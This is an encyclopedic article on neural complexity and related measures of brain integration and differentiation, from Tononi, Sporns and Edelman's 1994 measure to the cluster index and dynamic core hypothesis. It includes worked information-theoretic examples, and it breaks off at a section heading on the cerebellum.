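# Measures of brain complexity and consciousness, from neural complexity (1994) to the perturbational complexity index

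## Consciousness, integration and differentiation: the background

Measures of brain complexity quantify how far a brain's activity is both unified and varied. Researchers compute them from that activity or from a model of the brain's wiring. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman published the first such measure, neural complexity, in 1994. Four years later, Tononi and Edelman proposed that this complexity accompanies consciousness. They expected it to be high while a person is awake or dreaming, and low in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and during generalised epileptic seizures. Later researchers developed measures for use in living people, including the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which they use to look for consciousness in brain-injured patients who cannot speak or move on request.

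In this work, "consciousness" means the capacity for any kind of experience, as Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) define it in *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of the field. Consciousness in this sense does not require self-reflection or language. A person who dimly feels an ache is conscious, and so is a dreamer.

### Level and content

Measures of brain complexity address conscious level, which is how conscious a subject is overall, rather than conscious content, which is what the subject is conscious of. A waking person and a dreamless sleeper differ in level, while someone who hears a trumpet and someone who looks at a red wall differ in content. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, treats level and content as separate problems, and brain injuries give some support for separating them. Damage to certain parts of the cortex removes the perception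 of colour or visual motion and seems to leave the rest of experience intact. Widespread damage to the cortex and the thalamus (a relay structure beneath the cortex that exchanges signals with it) can abolish experience altogether.

Neurologists make a similar distinction in different terms. In *Comprehensive systematic review update summary*, a review for the American Academy of Neurology, Giacino, Katz and colleagues (2018) say that conscious behaviour requires both arousal, meaning wakefulness, and awareness of some content. The terms do not match exactly, because in hospitals "level of consciousness" often means arousal, which doctors score with bedside tools such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. Arousal and experience do not always occur together. Dreamers have vivid experiences while asleep, and some patients lie with open eyes but give no sign of experiencing anything, so a measure that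 tracked only wakefulness would get both cases wrong.

Tononi holds that consciousness comes in degrees. Most experiments, though, compare conditions in which people are plainly conscious with conditions in which they apparently are not, and a measure that separates the two well may not rank people within either condition by how conscious they are.

### How researchers decide that someone was conscious

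Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so every test of a brain measure relies on some outward sign. Sarasso and colleagues list three signs that the field accepts. The first is immediate report, in which an awake person says what he or she sees or feels. The second is delayed report, in which researchers ask people on waking what, if anything, they had been experiencing. The third is minimal but reliable behaviour, such as some brain-injured patients show. When all three are missing, researchers count the person as unconscious.

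| State | Outward condition | Usual verdict, and its ground |
|---|---|---|
| Waking | Awake and responsive | Conscious: immediate report |
| Dreaming, chiefly in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep | Asleep, unresponsive | Conscious: report of a dream on waking |
| Dreamless sleep, chiefly in non-REM sleep | Asleep, unresponsive | Unconscious: nothing to report on waking |
| General anaesthesia with most drugs | Unresponsive | Unconscious: no report then or later |
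| Anaesthesia with ketamine | Unresponsive | Conscious: report of experiences on waking |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS) | Eyes open at times, reflexes only | Counted as unconscious: no behavioural sign |
| Minimally conscious state (MCS) | Awake, mostly unresponsive | Conscious: slight but reproducible signs |

Ketamine is the most useful case for testing whether a brain measure follows experience or only responsiveness. A person under ketamine appears as unresponsive as a person under any other anaesthetic, but may describe long and vivid experiences on waking. Researchers can therefore compare two groups who behave alike but differ in what they report afterwards.

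These criteria can still misclassify people, because a report is positive evidence of consciousness, whereas the verdict "unconscious" rests on a lack of evidence. A sleeper who dreamt and forgot the dream would be wrongly classed as unconscious. This risk is modest in healthy volunteers, whom an experimenter can wake and question immediately, but much larger in patients.

### Patients who cannot answer

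After severe brain injury, some people fall into a coma, in which their eyes stay closed and they have neither arousal nor awareness. Some later open their eyes and regain cycles of sleep and waking, but make only reflex movements and never respond to commands. Doctors long called this the vegetative state, a term that the neurosurgeon Bryan Jennett and the neurologist Fred Plum coined in 1972 because "vegetative" functions such as breathing and digestion continue. In *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, Laureys, Celesia and colleagues (2010) proposed the name in their title, abbreviated UWS, as a replacement. They thought the old name demeaning because the public associated it with "vegetable". They chose "unresponsive", which describes only what an examiner can observe, over "unaware" because brain imaging had made them doubt that a doctor at the bedside could confirm the absence of awareness.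 Both names remain in use.

A patient in the minimally conscious state (MCS) shows slight and inconsistent signs of awareness that are still clear enough to tell from reflexes. A working group published criteria for the state in 2002. According to *Prognostic value of auditory evoked potentials in disorders of consciousness*, the diagnosis requires at least one reproducible sign of volition, such as following a simple command, speaking an intelligible word, or steadily tracking something with the eyes. Examiners commonly use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items in six groups. *New Behavioral Signs of Consciousness in Patients with Severe Brain Injuries* reports that 11 of these items indicate MCS.

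Signs of consciousness can be faint, as they were in some of the 32 confirmed MCS patients in *Prevalence of the Minimally Conscious State Among Institutionalized Patients in the Netherlands*. During a single examination with the scale, 15 of them followed something with their eyes and 13 moved reproducibly to command. Eight showed no sign of consciousness in that examination. The researchers diagnosed those eight from repeated examinations or from other behaviour. Across the whole group, such behaviour included finishing a song and anticipating the path of a moving ball.

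Doctors often miss signs of consciousness. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of 44 patients whom clinical teams had judged by consensus to be in UWS. When investigators re-examined them with a standardised scale, they found that 41% were in MCS. Poor eyesight or paralysis can hide a patient's awareness, and a conscious patient who has lost the use of language cannot follow commands. Laureys and colleagues describe Julia Tavalaro, who was conscious for more than six years in a care centre where people called her "the vegetable", and who later wrote her memoirs.

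These errors are the main practical reason for wanting a measure that does not depend on behaviour. They also make such a measure hard to test. If it indicates consciousness in a patient diagnosed with UWS, either the measure or the diagnosis may be wrong, and Giacino and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for deciding which. It is sounder to test the measure first on people who can say, then or later, whether they were conscious.

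### Each experience is one, and one of very many

Tononi and Edelman's 1998 proposal began from introspection. They noticed that any conscious moment is unified, in that a person takes in a scene as a whole, and highly specific, in that having one experience rules out an enormous number of others. They inferred that the underlying brain process must be both integrated, meaning that its parts depend on one another, and differentiated, meaning that it can enter a large number of distinct states.

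Anyone can partly check the unity of experience by trying to divide it. Nobody can choose to see the colours of a scene apart from its shapes, or to experience the left half of the visual field separately from the right half. Tononi interprets surgery that cuts the connections between the two hemispheres as producing two subjects of experience, each with a smaller repertoire than the original. A fully formed percept takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds to develop, and a single conscious moment lasts no more than two or three seconds. A brain measure should therefore assess unity and variety on roughly that time scale.

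Tononi illustrates the two properties with a pair of devices. In his thought experiment, a person faces a blank screen that switches on and off, and says "light" or "dark" each time. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, faces the same screen and beeps when it is lit. Both distinguish light from dark equally well. But the photodiode has two possible states, so its beep rules out only one alternative. When the person sees plain light, the experience rules out darkness and every other image the screen might have shown, including every frame of every possible film.

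A large repertoire of states cannot fully explain consciousness, however. Take an idealised digital camera with a chip of a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip can enter 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different states, enough to give every film frame its own state, yet few people would call the camera conscious. Tononi argues that the chip is a single system only from its owner's point of view, because no photodiode affects any other. Cutting the chip into a million pieces and leaving each in place would not change the picture, whereas disconnecting the parts of a person's cortex from one another would be catastrophic.

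The photodiode is integrated but barely differentiated, the camera is differentiated but not integrated, and the person is both integrated and differentiated. This argument is limited because it relies on a shared intuition that the devices have no experience, and because people differ from cameras in many other ways, such as being alive. At most, it suggests that both properties are necessary for consciousness, and it gives no reason to think that together they are sufficient.

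### Why synchrony alone, or randomness alone, will not do

Brains can behave much like either device. In a generalised seizure, and to a lesser degree in deep non-REM sleep, very many neurons fire and fall silent together. Consciousness is usually at a low during such a seizure, though it should peak if integration were all that mattered. Sarasso and colleagues conclude that measuring how far synchronous activity spreads across the brain is not sufficient, because the spread does not show whether the activity is varied or repeats one stereotyped pattern.

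Measuring variety alone misleads in the other direction. If every patch of cortex produced random activity independently of its neighbours, a recording of the whole would hardly ever repeat a pattern, and it would get the highest score on any measure of unpredictability. But the cortex would be no more integrated than the camera chip. Sarasso and colleagues argue that a measure of randomness alone cannot distinguish one system of interacting elements from a collection of independent ones.

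Simpler markers are also unreliable. The brain's overall energy use falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but it rises in generalised seizures, when people also lose consciousness. Large, slow "delta" waves in the electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp) usually accompany unconsciousness, but conscious people can show them after taking the drug atropine, and so can some children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder. The P3b, an electrical response that appears after a noticed sight or sound, occurs in too few conscious patients to be of much use for diagnosis. These failures don't prove that complexity is a better marker, but they explain why researchers looked for a quantity that falls both when activity becomes uniform and when it breaks into independent parts.

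### Entropy and mutual information

To put a number on repertoire and dependence, researchers borrowed two quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die, with six, has about 2.6 bits. A loaded die has less, since one can partly guess the result. The camera chip, if all its states are equally likely, has 1,000,000 bits. Entropy thus expresses the size of a repertoire, and it gives extra weight to repertoires whose states all get used.

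The second quantity, mutual information, measures how much two things have to do with each other. For two parts A and B it is

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

where H(AB) is the entropy of the two taken together. Put another way, it is the number of bits by which learning the state of one part reduces uncertainty about the other.

For two fair coins, A and B, the entropies H(A) and H(B) are 1 bit each. If the coins fall independently, the pair has four equally likely outcomes, H(AB) is 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the coins are linked so that they always land the same way up, the pair has only two outcomes, H(AB) is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so seeing one coin tells you how the other landed. If the link is looser and the coins agree three times out of four, the two matching outcomes have a probability of 3/8 each and the two mismatched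 ones 1/8 each, so H(AB) is about 1.81 bits and the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

With the two coins, more integration always means less differentiation. Because each coin has 1 bit of entropy, H(AB) equals 2 bits minus the mutual information, so each bit of dependence reduces the pair's repertoire by one bit. The independent coins resemble the camera, with a large repertoire but no integration, and the locked coins resemble a seizure, which is integrated but has a small repertoire. In a system with many parts, small groups can be nearly independent of each other while the system as a whole remains integrated. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman set out to measure this combination.

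Mutual information also does not show what causes a dependence. It is the same whether coin A moves coin B, coin B moves coin A, or a hidden magnet moves both. In brain recordings, activity in two areas may rise and fall together only because a third area drives both, so their statistical dependence does not show whether they interact.

Neural complexity, introduced in 1994, is built from mutual information, so it measures correlation rather than causal influence. The dynamic core hypothesis of 1998 linked it to consciousness and to particular brain circuits. In the early 2000s Tononi and colleagues introduced integrated information (Φ) to capture causal influence. A few years later Anil Seth and colleagues introduced causal density, which has a similar aim but requires less computation. From 2005 onwards various groups also applied measures of entropy and pattern variety to ordinary brain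 recordings. PCI, introduced in 2013, tests causal influence more directly. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is.

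## Neural complexity: the 1994 measure

Neural complexity, or C_N, is high when small groups of units are almost independent but the system as a whole is strongly dependent. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced it in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), and other researchers often call it TSE complexity after their surnames. Local areas of the cortex differ in structure and function, yet they work together when an animal perceives and acts. The three researchers first used the measure to study which patterns of wiring allow both. They expressed the specialisation of areas as functional segregation, the relative statistical independence of small groups of units.

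### Definition and derivation

Take a system X of n units, which may be single neurons or whole groups of neurons. Its integration is the sum of the units' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

For two units, this is their mutual information. For any number of units, it is zero when they are all independent and grows as they become more dependent on one another. Satosi Watanabe had earlier proposed the same quantity as "total correlation", a name many papers still use.

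The formula also applies to any subset of the units. For each size k, one takes every subset of k units, works out its integration and averages the results, which gives ⟨I⟩ₖ. This average starts at 0 for k = 1, since a single unit has nothing to depend on, and reaches I(X) when k = n. If integration built up in proportion to size, a subset of k units would have (k/n)·I(X), and a graph of integration against size would be a straight line. Neural complexity adds up the gaps between that line and the actual averages:

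C_N(X) = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [ (k/n)·I(X) − ⟨I⟩ₖ ]

The gaps are wide when small subsets have much less than their proportional share of the integration, meaning that most of the dependence appears only in large groups. If all the units are independent, the line and the averages are both zero, so C_N is zero.

The same quantity has a second form that is easier to interpret. Each unit belongs to a fraction k/n of the subsets of size k, so ⟨I⟩ₖ equals (k/n)·Σ H(xᵢ) − ⟨H⟩ₖ, where ⟨H⟩ₖ is the average entropy of those subsets. When one puts this into the definition, the entropies of the single units cancel. The term for k = n is zero, which leaves

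C_N(X) = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ [ ⟨H⟩ₖ − (k/n)·H(X) ]

Now consider the mutual information between a subset of size k and the rest of the system. It is the entropy of the subset, plus the entropy of the rest, minus H(X). Averaged over all subsets of that size, it comes to ⟨H⟩ₖ + ⟨H⟩ₙ₋ₖ − H(X). Summing this from k = 1 to n − 1 counts every average entropy twice and subtracts H(X) n − 1 times. Half the sum is therefore Σ ⟨H⟩ₖ − ((n − 1)/2)·H(X). The fractions k/n from 1/n to (n − 1)/n also add up to (n − 1)/2, so this is C_N again:

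C_N(X) = ½ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ ⟨MI(Xₖ ; X − Xₖ)⟩

To calculate neural complexity, one cuts the system in two in every possible way and measures the mutual information between the two pieces in bits. One then averages these values over all pieces of the same size and adds up the averages. The formula includes a factor of one half because the sum counts every cut twice, once from each side.

### A worked example with four units

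Suppose a system has four units, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that each has an entropy of 1 bit. The table compares five ways of linking them. XOR (exclusive or) gives 0 if its two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. In the even-parity system, three units are free and the fourth always takes the value that makes the number of 1s even.

| System | H(X) | I(X) | ⟨I⟩₂ | ⟨I⟩₃ | C_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
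| Four independent units | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit (a, a, a, a) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Even parity | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two copied pairs (a, a, b, b) | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| (a, b, a XOR b, a) | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.83 |

*All values are in bits.*

With two copied pairs, the whole system has 2 bits of integration, so the straight line passes through 0.5, 1 and 1.5 bits at sizes one, two and three. Single units have no integration. Of the six pairs, two consist of copies and have 1 bit each, while the other four have none, so the average is 0.33. Every group of three contains one copied pair and has 1 bit. The gaps between the line and these averages are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, which add up to a C_N of 1.67. In the last system, only one of the six pairs consists of copies, so the gap at size two widens to 0.83 and C_N rises to 1.83.

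The four copies and the even-parity system have the same C_N, although they are opposites in most respects. Any one of the four copies determines the other three, whereas any three units in the even-parity system are independent, and the constraint appears only across all four. But if either system is divided in two, in any way, the parts share exactly 1 bit. The average mutual information is therefore 1 bit at each of the three subset sizes, and C_N is half the sum, or 1.5 bits. By the same argument, n copies and n units with even parity both have a C_N of (n − 1)/2 bits.

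Tononi, Sporns and Edelman describe C_N as low when a system's components are completely dependent on one another. This description fits the four copies poorly, since their 1.5 bits is not far below the highest value in the table, but it fits large systems better. A group of k binary units cannot have more than k bits of entropy, nor more than the whole system has, so if the whole system has m bits, m being a whole number, C_N can be at most m(n − m)/2. For 100 copies of one bit, m is 1 and C_N is 49.5 bits. For 100 units with 50 bits of entropy between them, the limit is 1,250 bits. Complete dependence therefore gives a value that is low compared with what a system of that size might reach, but not near zero.

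### Redundancy and synergy

Since 1994, information theorists have developed terms for the difference between the copies and the parity system. Information is redundant if several units each carry it, and synergistic if it is available only from units taken together. The copies are a clear example of redundancy, and the parity system is a clear example of synergy. C_N has the same value for both systems, so it does not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

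A later quantity, the O-information, does. Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues developed it, and Varley (2024), in *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information*, writes it in terms of integration:

Ω(X) = (2 − n)·I(X) + Σ I(X without xᵢ)

A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy does. For the four copies, the whole has 3 bits of integration and each group of three has 2, so Ω is −6 + 8 = +2. For even parity, the whole has 1 bit and the groups of three have none, so Ω is −2. However, the O-information also fails to distinguish some systems, since it is zero for the two copied pairs, the system with the XOR unit, and four independent units. It indicates which kind of dependence prevails but not how much dependence there is, so it can supplement C_N but not replace it.

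Varley also split the integration of a three-unit system into 18 components, each of which is the information available from a particular combination of units and from no simpler one. C_N is a weighted sum of these components. Information available from any single unit has a weight of −1, information available only from all three together has a weight of +1, and most of the other weights fall in between. Varley concludes that redundancy lowers C_N and synergy raises it. He also infers that the presence of synergy reflects a balance between integration and segregation, so synergy is not just another kind of integration. In support, he cites human brain-imaging studies that found redundancy mostly within tightly integrated groups of brain regions and synergy mostly between such groups.

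Three copies of a coin and three coins with even parity both have a C_N of 1 bit, although copies might be expected to score lower if redundancy counts against C_N. The simple rule for shared entropy that Varley uses as an illustration helps explain why. Three independent coins have 3 bits of entropy. One bit can be learned from any single coin, another takes any two coins, and the last takes all three. Compared with independent coins, three copies have lost the last two bits, while three coins with even parity have lost only the bit that takes all three. In the formula for C_N, the lost bit that takes two coins has a weight of zero and the lost bit that takes all three has a weight of +1. The C_N of both systems therefore comes from the component that Varley labels synergy.

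So a high C_N is compatible with a lot of repetition, and "synergy" in this decomposition is not the opposite of copying. Theorists disagree about which rule for shared entropy is right, and another rule might divide the bits differently, but C_N would stay the same.

### Gaussian systems and the 1994 simulations

To use the definition directly, one needs the probability of every joint state of the system. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman avoided this by simulating networks whose activity follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The entropy of such a system depends only on its covariance matrix COV(X), which lists how strongly each unit varies and how far each pair of units varies together:

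H(X) = ½ ln[ (2πe)ⁿ |COV(X)| ]

Here |COV(X)| is the determinant of the matrix, a single number that shrinks as the units become more correlated. In the formula for C_N the constants cancel, which leaves

C_N(X) = ½ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ [ ⟨ln |COV|⟩ₖ − (k/n)·ln |COV(X)| ]

where the average runs over the covariance matrices of all subsets of size k. The result is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

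For two units with correlation r, the formula reduces to −¼ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.07 nats when r is 0.5 and 0.42 nats when r is 0.9. The value grows without limit as r approaches 1, so complete dependence can make C_N infinite in a Gaussian system. C_N stays finite in simulations because each unit has some noise of its own. The Gaussian formula also uses only pairwise covariances. Any two units of the even-parity system are uncorrelated, so the formula would give that system a C_N of zero, although the exact value is 1.5 bits. Researchers who apply the formula to non-Gaussian recordings will miss this kind of synergy.

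The simulations modelled areas of the cortex as networks of linear units. At each step, a unit's activity was the weighted sum of its inputs plus random noise that was independent of the noise in every other unit. The units had no task and received no stimulus, so any correlation between them came from the wiring. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman then varied the wiring and found that several features of real cortex went with high values of C_N:

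- a high density of connections;
- strong local connections that bind cells into neuronal groups;
- patchy connections between those groups, so that a group is linked to some others and not to all;
- many reciprocal connections, in which two units each send signals to the other.

In 1996 the same three researchers extended the measure to brains that receive stimuli. They defined the extension, matching complexity, as a system's C_N while it receives input, minus its C_N without input, minus the complexity that correlations in the input would produce on their own. The remainder is the complexity that arises because the input suits the system's internal connections. In their simulations, matching complexity was low when those connections were random and high when the researchers had adjusted them to amplify the correlations that the input tended to produce. A positive value for a single stimulus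 means that a small amount of sensory information produces a much larger increase in the mutual information among the brain's own parts. They took this as a way to express how a brain uses past experience to go beyond the information in a stimulus.

### Which connections matter

Simulations can show that a given kind of wiring goes with high C_N, but not why. Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2011) derived an explanation mathematically in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*. They also reported that the 1994 paper miscalculated the covariance matrix of its own model. They had corrected the calculation two years earlier, but they thought a model that advances in discrete steps was unrealistic, and they found that the corrected version probably did not support the intuitions behind C_N. They replaced it with a continuous-time model, in which each unit's activity decays towards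 zero but is also affected by noise and the other units. The numerical results of 1994 therefore need some caution, although the new model supports at least one of the main findings.

If connections are weak, the C_N of the continuous model is approximately

C_N ≈ ((n + 1)/48) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢⱼ² + wᵢⱼ·wⱼᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different units. A one-way connection of strength w adds w² to the sum. A reciprocal pair of connections, both of strength w, adds 4w², which is twice as much as two one-way connections placed between different units. This confirms, for weak coupling, that reciprocal connections raise C_N, and it shows by how much.

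The next term in the approximation is smaller and depends on two kinds of triangles of connections. In one, the connections form a closed loop, so that unit 1 drives unit 2, unit 2 drives unit 3, and unit 3 drives unit 1. In the other, unit 1 drives unit 3 both directly and through unit 2. The derivation suggests that longer cycles also matter, but less as they get longer. De Lucia and colleagues (2005) had earlier derived different terms. Barnett and colleagues attribute the difference to a misreading of the definition. They say De Lucia's group in effect treated each subset as isolated from the network, whereas C_N concerns subsets that are still connected to the rest of it.

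Barnett and colleagues then tested the familiar idea that C_N should peak somewhere between order and randomness. They placed the units on a ring and made connections less likely as distance increased. They varied a single parameter to change the network from an orderly lattice, in which units connect only to near neighbours, to a fully random graph. In most cases C_N had no peak in the middle and fell as the network became more random, because reciprocal connections became rarer. Unless the connections were rescaled, a peak in the middle was possible only if they were inhibitory on balance, which is probably not true of the mammalian cortex.

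A peak did appear when the researchers rescaled the connections to give every network the same overall coupling strength. They used random networks of 30 units in which about four in five connections were excitatory. Even with this rescaling, the peak vanished when units averaged more than about five incoming connections. Whether C_N is highest for a mixture of order and randomness therefore depends on how sparse the network is and how researchers make networks comparable.

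*Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity* (Barranca, 2025) builds on this approximation to examine whether wiring like that of the macaque cortex raises C_N. In the macaque cortex, connections between regions weaken with distance, and their strengths range over several orders of magnitude. Barranca's model has nine regions on a three-by-three grid, each with 100 "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which accumulate input until their voltage reaches a threshold, then fire and reset. Within a region, most connections join neighbours and a few reach further. Between regions, the probability of a connection falls with distance. Barranca varied how quickly it falls and the overall density of connections, and generated ten networks for each combination of settings.

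He calculated two kinds of complexity for regions rather than single neurons. He calculated "structural complexity" by applying Barnett and colleagues' approximation to the strengths of the connections between the nine regions, and "dynamical complexity" by applying the Gaussian formula to the regions' average voltages during a simulation. Both were highest when connections reached an intermediate distance, while the density of connections made little difference to structural complexity. When connections were very short, the regions were nearly uncorrelated, and when they were very long, the whole network fired in synchrony. At intermediate distances, some sets of neurons fired together and others did not, and the strengths of the connections between regions spanned three to four orders of magnitude, close to what anatomists have measured in macaques.

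The result held in larger grids, with transmission delays, and when a fifth of local connections were weakly inhibitory. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' finding that rescaling matters, since Barranca divided the strength of each connection between regions by the number of connections its target neuron receives. But the two forms of complexity did not match exactly. Dynamical complexity was moderate rather than low in the synchronous networks, where the formula is unreliable because the activity was far from Gaussian. The study shows that such wiring can produce high C_N in a model, but it includes no brain recordings and cannot show that cortical wiring evolved for this reason.

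### Complexity near a critical point

Other work relates C_N to the idea that brains operate near a critical point, the boundary between neural activity that soon dies out and activity that spreads without end. At this point, each active neuron activates one other on average, and bursts of activity, called neural avalanches, occur in all sizes. Timme, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue*, tested whether C_N is highest there.

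The researchers first simulated a grid of 100 neurons. An active neuron had a fixed probability of activating each of its four neighbours at the next step, and they varied this probability from 0.2 to 0.3. In an infinitely large grid, the critical value is near 0.25. C_N peaked at about 0.265, as did susceptibility, a standard marker of criticality that measures the size of fluctuations in total activity. C_N rose again as the probability approached 0.3, but the researchers traced this to a bias, because more active networks supplied more data and more data gave higher values.

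They then analysed 435 recordings of neurons taken from the hippocampus of rat embryos and grown in dishes on arrays of electrodes. Most recordings captured about 100 neurons. In most of the cultures, each active neuron was followed by slightly less than one other on average, which puts them close to the critical point. The researchers did not push the cultures through that point, so they could not observe a peak in living tissue and had only indirect evidence for one. C_N fell when they randomised the data in ways that also weakened the markers of criticality. Across recordings, C_N had a weak correlation of 0.23 with susceptibility, meaning that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on the simulation.

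One randomisation swapped spikes between neurons in a way that preserved each neuron's firing rate and the number of neurons active at each moment, but disrupted the pairing of particular neurons. To the researchers' surprise, C_N barely changed. In these cultures, then, it mostly reflected the rise and fall of activity across the whole dish and the large differences in firing rate between neurons. It was not good evidence that specialised groups of neurons were exchanging information.

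Timme and colleagues also used a slightly different formula, in which the straight line starts from zero at a single unit, and they divided the total by the number of units. Apart from that division, their quantity equals C_N − I(X)/2. The change alters the order of the five systems in the table. Four copies fall from 1.5 bits to 0, the same as independent units, and even parity now has the highest value, 1 bit. This version fits the description "low when completely dependent" better than the original. Because the formulas differ, values of "neural complexity" from different papers may not be comparable.

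### Limits of the measure

A system of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, about a million for 20 units and a billion for 30. Barnett and colleagues judged the exact calculation infeasible for their networks of 30 units. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of subsets, as Timme and colleagues did with up to 100 for each size, or merge neurons into larger units, as Barranca did. Avena-Koenigsberger, Goñi and colleagues (2014), in *Using Pareto optimality to explore the topology and dynamics*, instead used an approximation that assumes weak correlations. They applied it to maps of human brain wiring that divide the cortex into about 1,000 regions, but limited their study to the right hemisphere, partly because of the amount of computation required.

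Lack of data is at least as serious a problem. Estimating an entropy directly means counting how often each joint state occurs. Timme and colleagues analysed 59 minutes of each recording, typically in steps of about 7 milliseconds, or roughly 500,000 observations. Twenty neurons that are each either active or silent have over a million possible joint states, so most of these would never occur in the recording even if all were equally likely. The researchers therefore found the largest group of neurons they could sample adequately and calculated a corrected value for that group. The Gaussian formula requires far less data, but it leaves out every dependence that covariance does not capture.

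Whichever method they choose, researchers must assume that the activity is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout the recording. Barranca notes that this assumption is more plausible for spontaneous activity, sleep or anaesthesia than for a brain responding to rapid or unpredictable stimuli. The assumption also makes C_N poorly suited to momentary experience, because a conscious moment lasts a few seconds at most, whereas C_N summarises a long stretch of activity in one number.

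C_N depends on how often each joint state occurs, not on the order in which the states follow one another. When Timme and colleagues shuffled the sequence of network states in a model, the pattern of avalanches changed dramatically but C_N did not. Because C_N is built from mutual information, it also does not show which units influence which, a question that integrated information and causal density later addressed. For example, if one unit in Barnett and colleagues' model excites another, which inhibits it in return with equal strength, their activities are uncorrelated at any given moment. C_N is then zero, although each unit constantly drives the other. The two terms in Barnett and colleagues' formula cancel (w² − w² = 0), and the exact solution agrees. Researchers must also decide what counts as a unit and where the system ends before they can calculate C_N. Tononi and Edelman later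 adopted a separate measure, the functional cluster, to find the system's boundary.

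## The dynamic core, and whether selection favours complexity

In 1998 Tononi and Edelman combined neural complexity with a measure of where an interacting system ends. They used the two to propose which neurons contribute to consciousness at any given moment. Their dynamic core hypothesis makes two claims:

- A group of neurons contributes directly to experience only while it belongs to a functional cluster. This is a set of neuronal groups, spread over the cortex and thalamus, that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain and become highly integrated within a few hundred milliseconds.
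- The cluster sustains experience only if its activity is also highly differentiated, which gives it a high C_N.

Tononi and Edelman called this cluster the dynamic core. Its membership shifts constantly, and a group of neurons can leave it while still firing, so the core has no fixed anatomical location. Edelman thought that no two people could have identical core activity.

According to Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, the hypothesis holds that high C_N may be necessary for consciousness but is not sufficient. Edelman kept to that position. Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011), in *Biology of consciousness*, argued that no measure of integration alone can account for experience, because conscious states also unfold over time, are about things, and change with attention. Tononi went further in his later theory, which holds that integrated information (Φ) alone adequately measures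 how much consciousness a system has.

### The cluster index

To find the boundary of a functional cluster, one compares the dependence inside a subset S of the system X with the dependence between that subset and everything else:

CI(S) = I(S) / MI(S ; X − S)

The numerator is the integration within the subset, and the denominator is its mutual information with the rest of the system. An index near 1 means the subset's elements are about as strongly tied to the rest of the system as to one another. A functional cluster is a subset that has an index well above 1 and contains no smaller subset with a higher index.

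Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, form a chain in which each unit depends on the others only through its immediate neighbours. Each unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A and B agree 19 times out of 20, as do C and D, but B and C agree only three times out of four. Each strong link carries 0.71 bits of mutual information, and the weak link carries 0.19 bits.

| Subset | Integration inside | Mutual information with the rest | Cluster index |
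|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.71 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| B, C | 0.19 | 1.31 | 0.14 |

*The first two columns of figures are in bits.*

A and B form a functional cluster, and by symmetry so do C and D. Adding C to A and B increases the integration inside the subset, but the index falls because the strong link between C and D now crosses the subset's boundary. B and C are neighbours but don't form a cluster, because B is much more strongly linked to A, and C to D.

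If A and B always agreed, their index would rise to 5.3, although the pair would then have only two possible states instead of four. Tighter coupling can therefore raise the cluster index even when it reduces the number of possible states. A hundred neurons that always fired together would have a high cluster index, but their C_N would be low for a system of that size. This is why Tononi and Edelman also required high complexity within the cluster.

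Like C_N, the index reflects correlation, not causal influence, and the number of subsets to check doubles with every added unit.

### Reentry

Tononi and Edelman proposed that reentry binds distant brain areas within a fraction of a second while still letting each perform its own function. Reentry is the ongoing signalling between areas over many parallel, reciprocal connections. It differs from feedback in engineering, where a single fixed loop carries an error signal back to a controller, because many areas influence one another at once and none controls the others.

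Reentrant signals can also make a brain area respond roughly as it would to a sight or sound, even when no such input is arriving. Edelman and colleagues regard this as a basis for memory and thought, and it suggests how a sleeping brain could dream.

Reentry is one of three parts of Neural Darwinism, Edelman's wider theory of the brain, in which "selection" acts on groups of neurons within an individual's lifetime. Development first produces a large variety of these groups. Experience then strengthens the connections of some groups and weakens those of others, and reentry coordinates the results. Edelman separately uses natural selection, which acts on populations over generations, to explain why animals have brains organised in this way.

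Edelman and colleagues support the role of reentry with a binocular rivalry experiment, in which Ramesh Srinivasan and colleagues showed people a different image in each eye. People then see only one image at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds. The images flickered at different frequencies, so the researchers could pick out the brain's response to each in magnetic recordings taken outside the head. When a person consciously saw an image, activity at its frequency became more coherent between distant sensors. This fits the claim that conscious perception involves rapid integration across the cortex. But coherence between pairs of sensors doesn't show where the dynamic core's boundary lies, and high coherence is also compatible with stereotyped activity, so the experiment did not test the whole hypothesis.

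### Why the cerebellum and basal ganglia stay outside

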